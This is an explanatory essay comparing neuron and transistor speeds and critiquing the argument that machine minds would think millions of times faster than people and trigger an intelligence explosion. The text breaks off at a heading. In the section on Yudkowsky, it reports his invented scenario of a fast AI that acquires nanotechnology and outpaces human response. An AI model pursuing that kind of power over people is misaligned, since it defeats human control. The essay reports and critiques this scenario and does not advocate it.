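# The speed of human thought, the speed of computers, and the claim that machines will outthink people

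## What is the claim that machines will think millions of times faster than people?

The human brain and the digital computer both process information by passing electrical signals through very large numbers of small parts, but the computer's parts are much faster. A nerve cell's signal lasts about a thousandth of a second, and the cell then needs time to recover, while a switch on a modern chip can turn on and off billions of times a second. Since the middle of the twentieth century, mathematicians, philosophers and writers on artificial intelligence have drawn conclusions from this difference. The boldest view is that a machine that could think at all would think thousands or millions of times faster than a person, would therefore outthink people, and would go on to design machines better than itself.

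Physiologists and engineers can measure the difference in speed between the components of brains and computers. Its implications for whole minds are far less settled, but popular versions of the claim tend to treat a difference in component speed as a difference in the speed of thought.

### Neurons, transistors and measures of speed

A neuron, or nerve cell, signals by sending an electrical pulse, called an action potential or spike, along its axon (its long outgoing branch). In *The Computer & the Brain* (1958), the mathematician John von Neumann wrote that the pulse is about 50 thousandths of a volt and lasts about a millisecond. A neuron's spikes all look much alike, whatever triggers them, so a spike's meaning depends on which cell fired and when. The axon ends at a synapse, a junction where the neuron influences the next one, usually by releasing a chemical. One incoming spike is seldom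 enough to make the next neuron fire. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch wrote that pulses from several cells usually have to arrive within one or two tenths of a millisecond of each other. After a spike comes the refractory period, a short time in which the neuron cannot fire again or fires less readily. This limits a neuron's firing rate, but most neurons fire far more slowly than the limit allows. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* gives a best guess of 0.1 to 2 spikes a second for the average neuron in the human brain.

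A transistor is an electronic switch, in which a small voltage at one terminal controls whether current flows between two others. A modern chip holds billions of them, wired into circuits that add, compare and store numbers. A regular electrical pulse keeps these circuits in step, and the clock rate is the number of cycles a processor runs through each second. A 2-gigahertz processor runs through two billion cycles a second, each lasting half a nanosecond, or half a billionth of a second. A multiplication may take several cycles, and fetching a number from the main memory may take hundreds.

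"Fast" can refer to latency or throughput, which are easy to confuse. Latency is the time from the start of one operation to its result. Throughput is the amount of work finished per unit of time, including work done in parallel. An oven that bakes 100 loaves in 40 minutes has a latency of 40 minutes and a throughput of 150 loaves an hour. Ten such ovens bake 1,500 loaves an hour, but each loaf still takes 40 minutes.

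Whether extra workers help depends on the job. Ten clerks can add up ten columns of figures in the time one clerk needs for one column, because no column depends on another. This is parallel work. The clerks can't divide up a long division in the same way, because each digit of the answer depends on the remainder left by the digit before. Steps that each need the result of the previous one are called serial steps. Adding clerks doesn't make a chain of serial steps finish sooner, but speeding up each step or finding a method with fewer steps does.

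The same distinction applies to the language models behind chatbots. A language model produces text in units called tokens. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so a 300-word answer takes about 400 tokens. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the model must produce the tokens of a single answer one after another, although a data centre can work on thousands of answers at once. A company can therefore truthfully report a very high total of tokens per second while each customer still has to wait for the words to appear.

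The component speed ratio is the speed of an electronic part divided by the speed of the neural part it is compared with. The thinking speed-up is how many times faster than a person a machine completes the same mental work. People want to know the thinking speed-up, but nobody can calculate it from the component speed ratio without some account of how the parts do the work.

### The argument in four steps

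Writers seldom set the argument out in full. Put in order, it runs:

1. Electronic parts are far faster than neural parts.
2. A mind that ran on electronic parts would think correspondingly faster than a person.
3. Such a mind would surpass human thought.
4. It would build successors that surpass it in turn.

The argument assumes that somebody can build a machine mind, and Step 1 does not show that this is possible. Vacuum tubes, which did the transistor's job in early computers, were already far faster than neurons in the 1940s, but the computers that used them could not hold a conversation, even slowly.

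Each step can also fail even if the earlier ones hold. Step 2 would fail, for example, if electronic parts were a million times faster than neurons but the machine needed a million serial operations to do what the brain does in one. Step 1 would then be true, but the machine would think at human speed. It would think even more slowly if its circuits were idle much of the time while data travelled to and from memory.

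The weak reading of step 3 is that the machine gets through more thinking per calendar year than a person does, which follows almost by definition from step 2. The strong reading is that it solves problems no person would solve in any amount of time, which does not follow from speed alone. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge asked in 1993 whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. Much of the argument's force comes from treating proof of the weak reading as proof of the strong one.

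Step 4 is the "intelligence explosion", the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 term for machines designing better machines, which design better ones still, at a growing pace. The technological singularity is the hypothesised point at which such growth outruns human prediction or control, though many writers use the two terms interchangeably. A mind that surpassed human thought might not set off this growth. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) describe two opposing effects. Every advance makes the machines better at finding further advances, but the easiest improvements come first and later ones may be much harder. They suspect that the first effect would outweigh the second, but say that the rate of improvement is hard to estimate.

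A person can believe in step 4 without accepting step 2, and some of its defenders are careful to keep the two apart. Muehlhauser (2012) argues that an intelligence explosion is likely once machines reach human level, but he lists the claim that faster computers mean faster "thought" among those his case does not assume. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues likewise took AI to be mainly a software problem. They thought fast hardware would matter once someone had written the program, because there might then be plenty of computers to run many copies of it at high speed. Settling whether step 2 is true would therefore neither prove nor refute the intelligence explosion.

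### A year in half a minute

Writers who accept step 2 usually express the result as subjective time, which is the time a person would need to do the same thinking. A year of 365 days contains 31,536,000 seconds, so a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person would do a year's thinking in about 31.5 seconds.

| Thinking speed-up | Clock time for one subjective year | Subjective time in one calendar week |
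|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 hours 46 minutes | about 19 years |
| 10,000 | 53 minutes | about 190 years |
| 1,000,000 | 31.5 seconds | about 19,000 years |

At a millionfold speed-up, a machine would wait 23 subjective days for a person who took two seconds to answer a question, and more than 2,700 subjective years for a parcel that took one day to arrive. Any task that depends on people, deliveries or laboratory work would therefore seem extraordinarily slow to the machine.

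The word "subjective" is slightly misleading here, because the figure measures mental work and doesn't imply that the machine would feel a year go by, or feel anything. A machine that thought a million times faster than a person would do a year of human mental work in half a minute, but this calculation is not evidence that a machine would think that fast.

### Who made the argument

The people who first compared neurons with electronic parts drew modest conclusions, and some thought the neuron compared well. McCulloch, in an essay that cites work from 1948, judged nerve cells to be "about one thousandth as fast as vacuum tubes", though faster than electromagnetic relays. He was more struck by how small they were and how little power they used. He wrote that a vacuum-tube computer with as many relays as a human head has nerve cells would not fit into a large building, and that it would take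 Niagara Falls to power it and the Niagara River to cool it. He reckoned that ENIAC, one of the first large electronic computers, had no more relays than a flatworm has nerve cells. He thought computer designers would gladly have swapped their best relays for nerve cells.

Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) uses the same factor of a thousand. The paper asks whether a digital computer could answer typed questions so well that an interrogator would mistake it for a person. Turing remarks that the parts of computers of the time that corresponded to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do. He called this difference a "margin of safety" that "could cover losses of speed arising in many ways", and did not infer that a thinking machine would think a thousand times faster. He thought it was probably unnecessary to make the machines any faster.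 He saw programming as the hard part, and estimated that about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish it if none of their work was thrown away.

Of the four steps, Turing asserted the first and expected the machine to use up much of its speed advantage to reach human performance. He knew that computers were already much faster than people at some things, and pointed out that a man pretending to be the machine would give himself away at once by his slowness and inaccuracy in arithmetic. But he did not treat arithmetic as a guide to the speed of thinking in general.

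Von Neumann compared neurons with electronic parts in more detail. A signal crosses a synapse in a few ten-thousandths of a second, but he thought it fairer to count the time before a neuron can respond normally to a second stimulus, which he put at about 15 thousandths of a second. Vacuum tubes and transistors took between a millionth and a ten-millionth of a second, including their own recovery time. That made the electronic parts 10,000 to 100,000 times faster.

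He then compared this with the advantage neurons had in size and energy use, which was a factor of 100 million to a billion. Dividing the neurons' advantage by the electronics' advantage in speed, he found that brain tissue performed about ten thousand times as many operations per second as electronics that took up the same volume or used the same power. Engineers have since shrunk the transistor enormously, so the figures are only of historical interest, but the inference he drew from them has held up better. He reasoned that small, slow parts that use little energy suit a machine that does very many things at once, while fast, bulky parts suit one that does things in sequence, so he expected the brain to be highly parallel and computers to be more serial.

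Von Neumann also warned that parallel and serial work cannot always replace each other, which bears directly on step 2. Some operations need the results of earlier ones, so they cannot run side by side however many parts a machine has. A machine that does parallel work one piece at a time needs more memory to store all the intermediate results. He therefore did not regard his single "figure of merit" as completely valid, and he nowhere converted the speed of the parts into a speed of thought.

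Half a century later, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute that published the 2010 paper, used the comparison for a different purpose, to warn about AI in a chapter for the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). In his draft, Yudkowsky (2006) imagines a fast artificial intelligence that solves the problem of how proteins fold, has custom proteins made, and within about a week gains a first foothold in molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things atom by atom). He counts that week as 19,500 years of subjective time at a millionfold speed-up, though seven million days is closer to 19,200 years, a difference that hardly affects his point. He suggests that in so long a time the machine might well think of a faster method than waiting for a delivery. In this scenario, once the machine had equipment that worked as fast as it thought, events would follow its timescale,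 and people would have lost before they had decided to act.

Yudkowsky says plainly that he made up the scenario, which illustrates what a speed-up would mean if one existed. Although the mind in it thinks a million times faster than ours, it spends most of the week waiting for proteins to be made and delivered.

The best-known academic version of the argument is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom compared the peak firing rate of neurons, about 200 spikes a second, with the clock rate of a microprocessor, about 2 gigahertz, which is ten million times higher. He also compared the speed of signals along axons, at most 120 metres a second, with the speed of light. He used the term "speed superintelligence" for a mind that can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. The simplest example would be a whole brain emulation running on fast hardware. A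 whole brain emulation is a hypothetical computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain does.

The example is well chosen because an emulation would, by design, do the same mental work as the original, so only its speed would be in question. But much of the electronic speed advantage could disappear in this case. Yudkowsky had observed in his chapter that a faithful simulation has to copy every accident of biology that affects the processing, and so needs far more computing power than the brain itself has. If this extra computation used up a ten-million-fold speed advantage, the emulation would run no faster than the original.

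Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and philosopher, took the argument to a mass audience in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* (Harris, 2016), a talk with more than six million views on TED's website. He asks the audience to imagine a machine no smarter than an average team of researchers at Stanford or MIT. Because electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones, he says, "this machine should think about a million times faster" than the people who built it. It would do 20,000 years of human-level intellectual work in one week. Harris concludes that a country or company six months ahead of its rivals would be 500,000 years ahead. He also connects this to Good's intelligence explosion, so his talk contains all four steps.

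Harris's argument depends on the word "so", with which he infers the speed of thinking from the speed of circuits. In the talk, he doesn't say how many circuit operations a thought would need, or how many of them would have to happen in series. The 500,000 years is half a year multiplied by a million. It is the amount of thinking the leader would have done if the speed-up is real, but a lead in technology also depends on things that nobody can do by thinking. *Sam Harris TED Talk* (Davey, 2016), a summary for the Future of Life Institute, quotes the remark about circuits and goes straight on to the 20,000 years. It leaves out the sentence in which Harris moves from circuits to thinking, so a reader of the summary would not notice that the argument had a second step.

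Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the claim in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the book's website, they write that the laws of physics permit minds that think "tens of thousands (if not millions or billions) of times faster than humans". Unlike Harris, they explicitly allow for the machine's inefficiency. They calculate that even if a thousand transistor operations did the work of one spike, a machine could still think 10,000 times faster than a person. Turing allowed for this too with his margin of safety, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the speed ratio is now so large that most of the machine's advantage remains.

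Yudkowsky and Soares do not offer the calculation as a prediction of how many operations a full simulation of a neuron would take. They say it covers only the information that a spike carries, not the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. They report no scientific consensus on that computation, but they would be surprised if its shortest possible chain of serial steps ran to well over a thousand. Their case for step 3 rests on more than speed. The machine minds they describe also never sleep, copy themselves and share what they have learned, and Yudkowsky and Soares treat improvements in the quality of thought as a further advantage.

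## What limits the speed of a neuron?

Many physiologists of the early nineteenth century assumed that nerve signals travelled too fast for anyone to time. In 1850 the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz timed one in a frog. He took a leg muscle with its nerve still attached, gave the nerve an electric shock close to the muscle, and recorded how long the muscle took to twitch. When he shocked the nerve further from the muscle, the twitch came slightly later, and the extra delay was the time the signal took to travel the extra length of nerve. He calculated a speed of about 27 metres a second, less than a tenth of the speed of sound.

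Helmholtz's method measured only the time a signal takes to travel along the nerve. To make another neuron fire, the signal also has to cross a synapse, and the receiving neuron has to add it to its other inputs. These stages depend on different physical processes, and some take thousands of times longer than others.

### The spike

At rest, the inside of a neuron is about 70 millivolts (thousandths of a volt) negative compared with the outside. Pumps in the cell's membrane maintain the difference by moving sodium ions out and potassium ions in. The membrane also contains ion channels, proteins with a pore that can open and close. Some sodium channels open when the voltage across the membrane rises. If incoming signals push the voltage past a threshold, enough of these channels open for sodium to rush in, which raises the voltage further and opens more channels. The sodium channels then close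 automatically, potassium channels open, and potassium flows out until the voltage has fallen back.

The pace of this cycle depends on how quickly the proteins change shape, which depends heavily on temperature. In the giant axon of the squid, the channels open and close about three times as fast for every 10 degrees of warming. A millisecond is a fair round figure for a spike, but ion channels can work faster than that, and some neurons produce much shorter spikes. *Using ephaptic coupling to estimate the synaptic cleft resistivity* reports that in the calyx of Held, a very fast synapse in the auditory system, the spike's width at half its height narrows from 0.5 to 0.2 milliseconds as the animal matures.

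### Along the axon

An axon has to regenerate the spike along its length, because the current would otherwise leak away over a short distance. When sodium enters at one point, current spreads along the inside of the axon and brings the next stretch of membrane to its threshold, which opens the channels there. Each stretch takes time to charge and open its channels, and these delays add up. A thicker axon has less electrical resistance in its core, so the current reaches further before it fades. Myelin, a fatty insulation that supporting cells wrap around many axons, helps even more. It reduces leakage and the charge each stretch needs, and the spike regenerates only at the short gaps in the wrapping.

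Axons conduct signals at very different speeds. Thin axons without myelin in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, conduct at about 0.2 metres a second, according to *Cortical dynamics in hand/forelimb S1 and M1 evoked by brief photostimulation*. At that speed a signal takes 5 milliseconds to travel a millimetre and half a second to travel 10 centimetres. Bostrom's figure of 120 metres a second is near the top of the range for thick axons with myelin, and a signal at that speed travels 10 centimetres in less than a millisecond.

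The study behind that cortical figure used flashes of light to stimulate a mouse's hand. The sensory cortex responded after 15 milliseconds on average, and the motor cortex 10 milliseconds later. The signal travelled about 4.5 centimetres from the hand to the sensory cortex, at an estimated effective speed of 3 metres a second, and then about 1.4 millimetres to the motor cortex, at only 0.14 metres a second. Both routes include synapses, so these are not the speeds of axons alone.

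Figures for humans are harder to get. *Connectivity Gradient in the Human Left Inferior Frontal Gyrus* describes stimulating part of the frontal lobe during brain surgery and recording the responses elsewhere in the cortex. The slope of delay against straight-line distance implied a speed of 13.2 metres a second, but distance accounted for less than 5% of the variation. The fitted line also has a delay of 8.2 milliseconds at zero distance, which is longer than a signal would take to travel 10 centimetres at the fitted speed. Because the fit is so loose, neither number is very reliable, though a large fixed delay would be expected if synapses and the responses of cells took up much of the time. Electrical recordings also tend to pick up fast axons more often than slow ones, as *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* points out, so speed estimates of this kind may be too high.

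### Across the synapse

The biophysicist Bernard Katz and his colleagues worked out what happens at the end of the axon by studying the junction between a frog's motor nerve and its muscle. His Nobel lecture, *On the quantal mechanism of neural transmitter release* (Katz, 1970), describes how the arriving spike opens calcium channels in the nerve ending. Calcium flows in and makes vesicles, tiny sacs full of transmitter, fuse with the membrane and empty into the gap. A resting nerve ending releases about one packet of transmitter a second, at random. A spike raises the probability of release so much that the ending releases a few hundred packets within a millisecond.

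One experiment in the lecture, which Katz and Ricardo Miledi had published in 1965, helps to show where the delay arises. They put a frog's muscle in a solution without calcium and placed a fine pipette of calcium next to the junction. While they held the calcium back, a spike reached the nerve ending at the same interval after every shock, but no transmitter came out. When they let a little calcium escape, single packets of transmitter came out in three of six trials, after a delay that varied. The spike's arrival time and the width of the gap stayed the same, so the variation must have come mainly from the release of the transmitter.

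Katz and Miledi (1967), in *The timing of calcium action during neuromuscular transmission*, then tested when calcium was needed. They blocked spikes with tetrodotoxin, triggered transmitter release with brief electrical pulses instead, and added calcium at different moments before and after each pulse. The calcium acted during a brief period before the transmitter appeared.

Synapses in a warm mammalian brain are faster than those in a cool frog. Sabatini and Regehr (1996), in *Timing of neurotransmission at fast synapses in the mammalian brain*, used optical methods to follow the voltage and calcium in nerve endings of the rat's cerebellum while they recorded the receiving cell electrically. At body temperature, the receiving cell began to respond 150 microseconds (millionths of a second) after the start of the spike. Vesicles fused about 60 microseconds after the calcium came in, which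 leaves about 90 microseconds for the calcium channels to open, the transmitter to cross and the first receptors to respond. Most of the calcium that drives release enters while the spike is falling at room temperature, but at body temperature the channels open fast enough to let in a significant amount while the spike is still rising.

The receptors at a fast synapse are ion channels that open when transmitter binds to them. *Effects of membrane potential, temperature and neostigmine on the conductance change* (1975) found that, at the junction between nerve and muscle in toads, the current from a single packet of transmitter usually took 50 to 300 microseconds to peak.

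### Is diffusion the bottleneck?

A common explanation for the slowness of neurons is that the transmitter has to drift across the gap by diffusion, the random jostling of molecules in a fluid. A short calculation shows that this is wrong. The typical time t for a molecule to diffuse a distance x in one direction is

t = x² / 2D

where D is the diffusion coefficient, a measure of how fast the substance spreads. *Synaptic Efficacy as a Function of Ionotropic Receptor Distribution*, a modelling study, uses a gap of 20 nanometres (0.02 micrometres) and a D of 0.4 square micrometres per millisecond for the transmitter glutamate, and gives a theoretical range of 0.2 to 1. With a value of 0.3, towards the slow end of the range, the crossing takes

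t = 0.02² / (2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.0007 milliseconds

or about 0.7 microseconds. That is less than half a percent of the 150 microseconds that Sabatini and Regehr measured. Even at the slowest value in the range, the crossing takes only one microsecond.

The transmitter also has to spread sideways to reach receptors further from the point of release. Common excitatory synapses are 200 to 300 nanometres wide, according to *Nanoscale diffusion in the synaptic cleft and beyond*. For spreading in two dimensions, the formula becomes t = x² / 4D, which gives about 19 microseconds from the centre of a 300-nanometre synapse to its edge. This is a small but not negligible part of the delay, and the response can begin before the transmitter reaches the outermost receptors.

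Diffusion is too slow for signalling over longer distances, because the time it takes grows with the square of the distance. At the same D, a molecule would need about 17 seconds to diffuse 100 micrometres, 28 minutes for a millimetre and more than six months for 10 centimetres. A spike in one of the cortex's slow, thin axons covers 100 micrometres in half a millisecond. It is this fast because the ions only cross the membrane, which is a few millionths of a millimetre thick, while the change in voltage travels along the axon. Nerves therefore use electrical pulses over long distances and chemical signals for the last 20 nanometres, where diffusion is almost instantaneous.

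### Adding up the inputs

One input usually produces only a small, brief rise in the receiving neuron's voltage. Wilbers, Galakhova and colleagues (2023), in *Structural and functional specializations of human fast-spiking neurons support fast cortical signaling*, measured these rises in human fast-spiking interneurons, which inhibit their neighbours very quickly. The cells were in healthy cortex that surgeons had removed to reach a tumour or the source of a patient's epilepsy. A single spike from a nearby cell raised the interneuron's voltage by an average of 1.65 millivolts. The rise took about 2 milliseconds, and more than a third of it remained nearly 18 milliseconds later.

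These interneurons fired at about −42 millivolts. One that starts from −70 has to climb 28 millivolts, which would take about 17 average inputs close together. The neuron may fire within a millisecond or two if the inputs arrive together, and much later or not at all if they are spread out. Because the membrane's charge decays slowly, inputs have much more time to add up than the tenth or two of a millisecond that McCulloch allowed. A membrane that lost its charge faster would give a briefer response, but inputs would have to arrive closer together, and more ions would leak through for the pumps to move back.

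Some connections are so much stronger than average that a single spike can fire an interneuron. Through such a connection, one pyramidal cell (the main type of excitatory neuron in the cortex) can very quickly inhibit another by exciting an interneuron between them. Wilbers and colleagues divided the delay into four stages, using their recordings for the first and last and a computer model for the two in between.

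| Stage | Human (ms) | Mouse (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| From the first cell's spike to the start of the interneuron's response | 1.31 | 1.14 |
| Input travels along the interneuron's branches to its cell body | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Interneuron starts its own spike | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| From the interneuron's spike to the start of inhibition in the second cell | 0.75 | 1.06 |
| Total | 3.5 | 3.45 |

Earlier recordings of the whole circuit in human cortex showed a delay of 3.72 milliseconds, close to the sum of the delays at each stage. Diffusion straight across the two synaptic gaps would take less than 1/2,000 of that time. About 1.5 milliseconds of the human delay arises inside the interneuron, between the start of its response and its own spike.

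Most of the cortex doesn't need to be this quick, and some of its circuits are far slower. A similar loop through a different type of interneuron, the Martinotti cell, has the same number of synapses but takes about 100 milliseconds, nearly thirty times as long. Longer axons also add to the delay. Budd and Kisvárday (2012) concluded in *Communication and wiring in the cortical connectome* that the delays from travel along axons and from summing inputs are mostly of the same order of magnitude. Improving only the wiring or only the speed of the cells would therefore not make the cortex much faster.

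### Highest and average firing rates

For the first millisecond or so of the refractory period, a neuron cannot fire again because its sodium channels stay shut whatever the voltage. The refractory period lasts several milliseconds more, until the last of these channels have recovered and potassium has stopped flowing out. A recovery time of one millisecond would allow 1,000 spikes a second, but very few neurons come near that. Fast-spiking interneurons can fire several hundred times a second in bursts, and most pyramidal cells fire less often. Bostrom's peak of 200 spikes a second is a reasonable round number, though some neurons exceed it. Von Neumann's recovery time of 15 milliseconds would limit neurons to about 67 spikes a second, but many can fire faster.

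Synapses also need time to recover, since a rapid series of spikes can use up vesicles faster than the nerve ending replaces them. *High Bandwidth Synaptic Communication and Frequency Tracking in Human Neocortex* reports that human and mouse synapses recovered at markedly different speeds under controlled conditions. Evolution can evidently alter the speed of recovery, although the researchers could not predict how fast recovery would be in the brain of an active animal.

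AI Impacts estimates that the average rate is far lower, at 0.1 to 2 spikes a second. A neuron that fires once a second and needs 5 milliseconds to recover fully is ready to fire 99.5% of the time, so the refractory period can't explain the low average.

Energy explains much of the difference. Each spike lets sodium in and potassium out, and the cell spends energy pumping them back. Clearing away and repackaging the transmitter also takes energy, as does restoring the ions that crossed the receiving cell's membrane. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* says that the brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of the body's energy at rest, and that communication takes four fifths of the energy used in the human cortex. Not all of this depends on the firing rate, since the pumps also have to make up for leaks in a silent cell. But if half of the brain's energy use were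 proportional to the firing rate, and every neuron fired ten times as often, the brain alone would need about 110% of the energy the whole body now uses at rest.

A neuron that fires once a second on average can still fire within a few milliseconds of a strong input. *Enhanced Release Probability without Changes in Synaptic Delay during Analogue–Digital Facilitation* cites evidence that in vision, hearing, smell and touch, the timing of the first spike alone can carry information about a stimulus. Comparing neurons with electronic parts therefore gives very different answers depending on whether one uses the average rate, the peak rate or the delay from one neuron to the next.

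### What more speed would cost

Thicker axons are faster, but they take up more room and use more energy. Vijay Balasubramanian, a physicist who studies neural coding, told Scientific American that doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but makes its pulses only about 40% faster. This fits the rule for axons without myelin, in which speed rises with the square root of the width. To double its speed, such an axon has to be four times as wide, which takes four times the energy and sixteen times the volume, because volume grows with the square of the width. A tenfold gain in speed would take 10,000 times the volume. In axons with myelin, speed rises roughly in proportion to width, so a tenfold gain would take 100 times the volume. *Short-range human cortico-cortical white matter fibers have thinner axons* notes that axons with myelin also use energy when they are idle.

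The extra volume also pushes neurons apart, which can cancel the gain. If a brain consisted entirely of axons without myelin, and every axon doubled in width, the brain would have to double in length, width and height to keep the same connections. Signals would then travel twice as far at 1.4 times the speed, so they would arrive about 40% later. Real brains contain more than wiring, so thickening the axons helps up to a point. *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter* calculates that local circuits have an optimal wire width, beyond which thicker wires add both volume and delay.

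Wiring already takes up much of the space in large brains. White matter, which is mostly long axons and their myelin, makes up 48% of the cerebrum in humans but only about a third in smaller primates, according to *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity*. Even so, larger primate brains have proportionally fewer long-range connections, and signals have to take longer paths. Many axons in human white matter also remain thin and slow, partly because there is no room to thicken them all.

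At a smaller scale, Budd and Kisvárday describe an analysis of 19 axons from the visual cortex of cats. The branches of these axons were 10 to 20% longer in total than the minimum needed to reach all their synapses, which made the routes from the cell to its synapses much shorter. Trees with the shortest possible routes would have needed far more axon. Speed has evidently mattered enough in evolution to justify some extra axon, but not much.

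Smaller neurons could sit closer together and would need shorter wires, but noise limits how small they can be. Ion channels are so small that heat alone can open or shut them, so a neuron needs many of them to produce a reliable signal. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that axons become "impossibly noisy" at widths of about 150 to 200 nanometres, where the accidental opening of a single channel can set off a spike. The brain's thinnest axons probably already produce about six accidental spikes a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100. Stiffer channel proteins would be less sensitive to heat, but the cell would need more energy to operate them.

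None of this proves that brains are as fast as they could be. Human fast-spiking interneurons have longer branches than those of mice but are equally fast. Wilbers and colleagues attribute this partly to larger synapses, which they expect to use substantially more energy. Natural selection can evidently make particular cells faster without using more energy than the animal can supply, but it is much harder to see how it could make the whole brain ten times faster. The myelinated axons would need 100 times their present volume, even ignoring the greater distances this would put between cells, and the ion channels, vesicles and receptors would all have to work faster too.

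## How fast are electronic circuits, and how large is the gap?

A transistor, like a neuron, has to build up electric charge before it responds, but it needs far less charge and builds it up much faster. A typical transistor in a processor has a thin silicon channel beneath a control terminal, with a layer of insulation between them. Hardly any current can flow through the channel until a voltage on the control terminal draws electrons into it. Current then flows until the charge on the control terminal drains away.

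An electron crosses a channel 20 nanometres long in less than a picosecond (a trillionth of a second). Switching takes longer than that because each transistor also has to charge the wire at its output and the control terminals of the transistors that come next. The time is roughly

t = CV / I

where C is the capacitance (the charge needed per volt), V is the voltage and I is the current the transistor supplies. Round figures for a recent chip are half a femtofarad, 0.7 volts and 50 microamps, which give about 7 picoseconds. In that time about 2,200 electrons arrive. A neuron's spike lasts more than 100 million times as long.

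### Why a clock cycle is much longer than a switching time

Engineers combine transistors into logic gates, small circuits that compute things like whether two inputs are both on. Even a simple addition passes through a chain of gates. When a person adds 1 to 999 on paper, the carry has to move through every column before the left-hand digit is right, and in a circuit the carry has to move through the gates in the same way. At the end of each clock cycle, circuits called latches store the results and pass them on to the next stage. If the cycle ended before the slowest chain of gates had settled, the latches could store wrong numbers.

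Real World Tech's *Revisiting the FO4 Metric* works through the timing for an Intel Pentium 4 at 2 gigahertz. Each cycle lasts 500 picoseconds, of which the latches take about 90. The remaining 410 picoseconds are enough for about 16 gates in a row, at 25 picoseconds each. (The standard gate for this purpose is an inverter, which turns on to off and off to on, driving four others like it.)

Engineers can raise the clock rate by dividing the work into shorter stages, but each extra stage needs its own latches. Suppose they split the Pentium's 410 picoseconds of logic in half. Each stage would take 205 picoseconds plus 90 for the latches, so the clock could run at 3.4 gigahertz, 70% faster, and the processor would start new operations more often. But each operation would take 590 picoseconds instead of 500.

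Clock rate is therefore an unreliable guide to latency, and it doesn't give the number of instructions per second either. Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues report in *CPU DB* that Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, ran at up to 740 kilohertz but carried out 60,000 instructions a second, about one every 12 cycles.

### Fast signals and slow electrons

The electrons in a wire move very slowly. In a copper wire with a cross-section of one square millimetre, carrying one amp, they drift at about 0.07 millimetres a second, so an electron would take nearly four hours to travel a metre. The signal is a change in the electric field, and it covers that metre almost at once. Because the wire is already full of electrons, those at the far end start to move as soon as the change reaches them, just as water comes out of a full hose as soon as someone opens the tap.

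An axon also carries a change in voltage, but a wire has no ion channels to slow the signal. The signal's speed in a wire depends mainly on the surrounding insulation. *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (Farisco, Evers and Changeux, 2024) gives a speed of about half the speed of light for standard circuit boards. Light in an optical fibre travels at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or 200 million metres a second. That is two million times the speed of a signal in a fast axon, which travels at 100 metres a second.

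Signals are slower in the very thin wires on a chip because the wires have high resistance. The delay grows with the square of the wire's length, just as diffusion time grows with the square of distance. Designers therefore place amplifiers along the longer wires to regenerate the signal, as an axon regenerates a spike. Even so, signals on a chip often travel at less than a tenth of the speed of light.

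### Why clock rates stopped rising

Heat stopped the rise. Each time a gate charges and discharges its output, it turns an amount of energy equal to CV² into heat. The National Academies give the power of a chip as

power = N × C × f × V²

where N is the number of gates, C the capacitance each one drives, f the clock rate and V the voltage. For decades engineers could raise the clock rate without making each square millimetre of chip hotter. If they made every dimension half as large and halved the voltage, four times as many gates fitted into the same area, each with half the capacitance, and the clock could run twice as fast. Heat per unit of area changed by a factor of 4 × ½ × 2 × ¼, which is 1. This rule is called Dennard scaling, after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. In practice processors still used more power over time, as the National Academies point out, but the rule made very fast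 progress possible.

Dennard scaling depended on lowering the voltage, which engineers could not keep doing. A transistor never switches off completely, because heat gives a few electrons enough energy to get through. At room temperature, lowering a transistor's threshold by 60 millivolts can increase this leakage as much as tenfold. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) adds that voltages were difficult to reduce below 1 volt, and that the insulation under the control terminal leaked significantly once it was less than seven atoms thick. With the voltage fixed, halving every dimension and doubling the clock rate produces four times as much heat per unit of area.

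Clock rates levelled off between about 2005 and 2007. Physics Today's *Why we need to reinvent the transistor* (2010) puts the date at around 2005, The Shape of Code gives 2007, and a lecture from the University of Missouri–St. Louis says that a "Power Wall" has kept practical clock rates to around 4 gigahertz since 2006. Clock rates rose about 5,400-fold in the 35 years between the 4004 and 4-gigahertz chips. Another 20 years at the same pace would have brought them to about 540 gigahertz, but the fastest desktop processors now reach about 6, and AI chips typically run at around 2. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put more processors on each chip, which increases throughput but doesn't shorten a chain of serial steps.

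Bostrom's 2014 figure of 2 gigahertz is therefore still fair. Computers have become far more powerful since then, but dividing clock rates by firing rates still gives much the same answer.

### Waiting for memory

A processor can only work at its clock rate if it has the data it needs. A computer's main memory stores each bit as a tiny charge on a capacitor. To read a bit, the memory chip connects the capacitor to a long wire shared with many others, and an amplifier detects the small change in voltage. This takes tens of nanoseconds. The request and the reply must also pass through several layers of circuitry, so the whole fetch may take about 100 nanoseconds, or 400 cycles at 4 gigahertz. A signal in a circuit board could travel 15 metres in that time, so the distance to the memory chips accounts for very little of the delay.

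The problem grew because processors improved faster than memory did. Birkoben and Kohlstedt (2022), in *Matter & Mind Matter*, describe a "memory gap", in which moving data takes longer than the arithmetic. Designers reduce the waiting with caches, small fast memories on the processor chip that hold recently used data. By a common rule of thumb, the share of cache searches that fail is inversely proportional to the square root of the cache's size. If engineers doubled the clock rate without speeding up the main memory, each failed search would take twice as many cycles, so they would need a cache four times as large to keep the share of time lost to waiting the same.

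Caches work well when a program uses the same data repeatedly, and a processor can fetch data early if it can predict what the program will need. Neither helps much when each step needs new data from an address that depends on the previous step. A chain of such steps runs at about 10 million steps a second, whatever the clock rate.

### The published ratios
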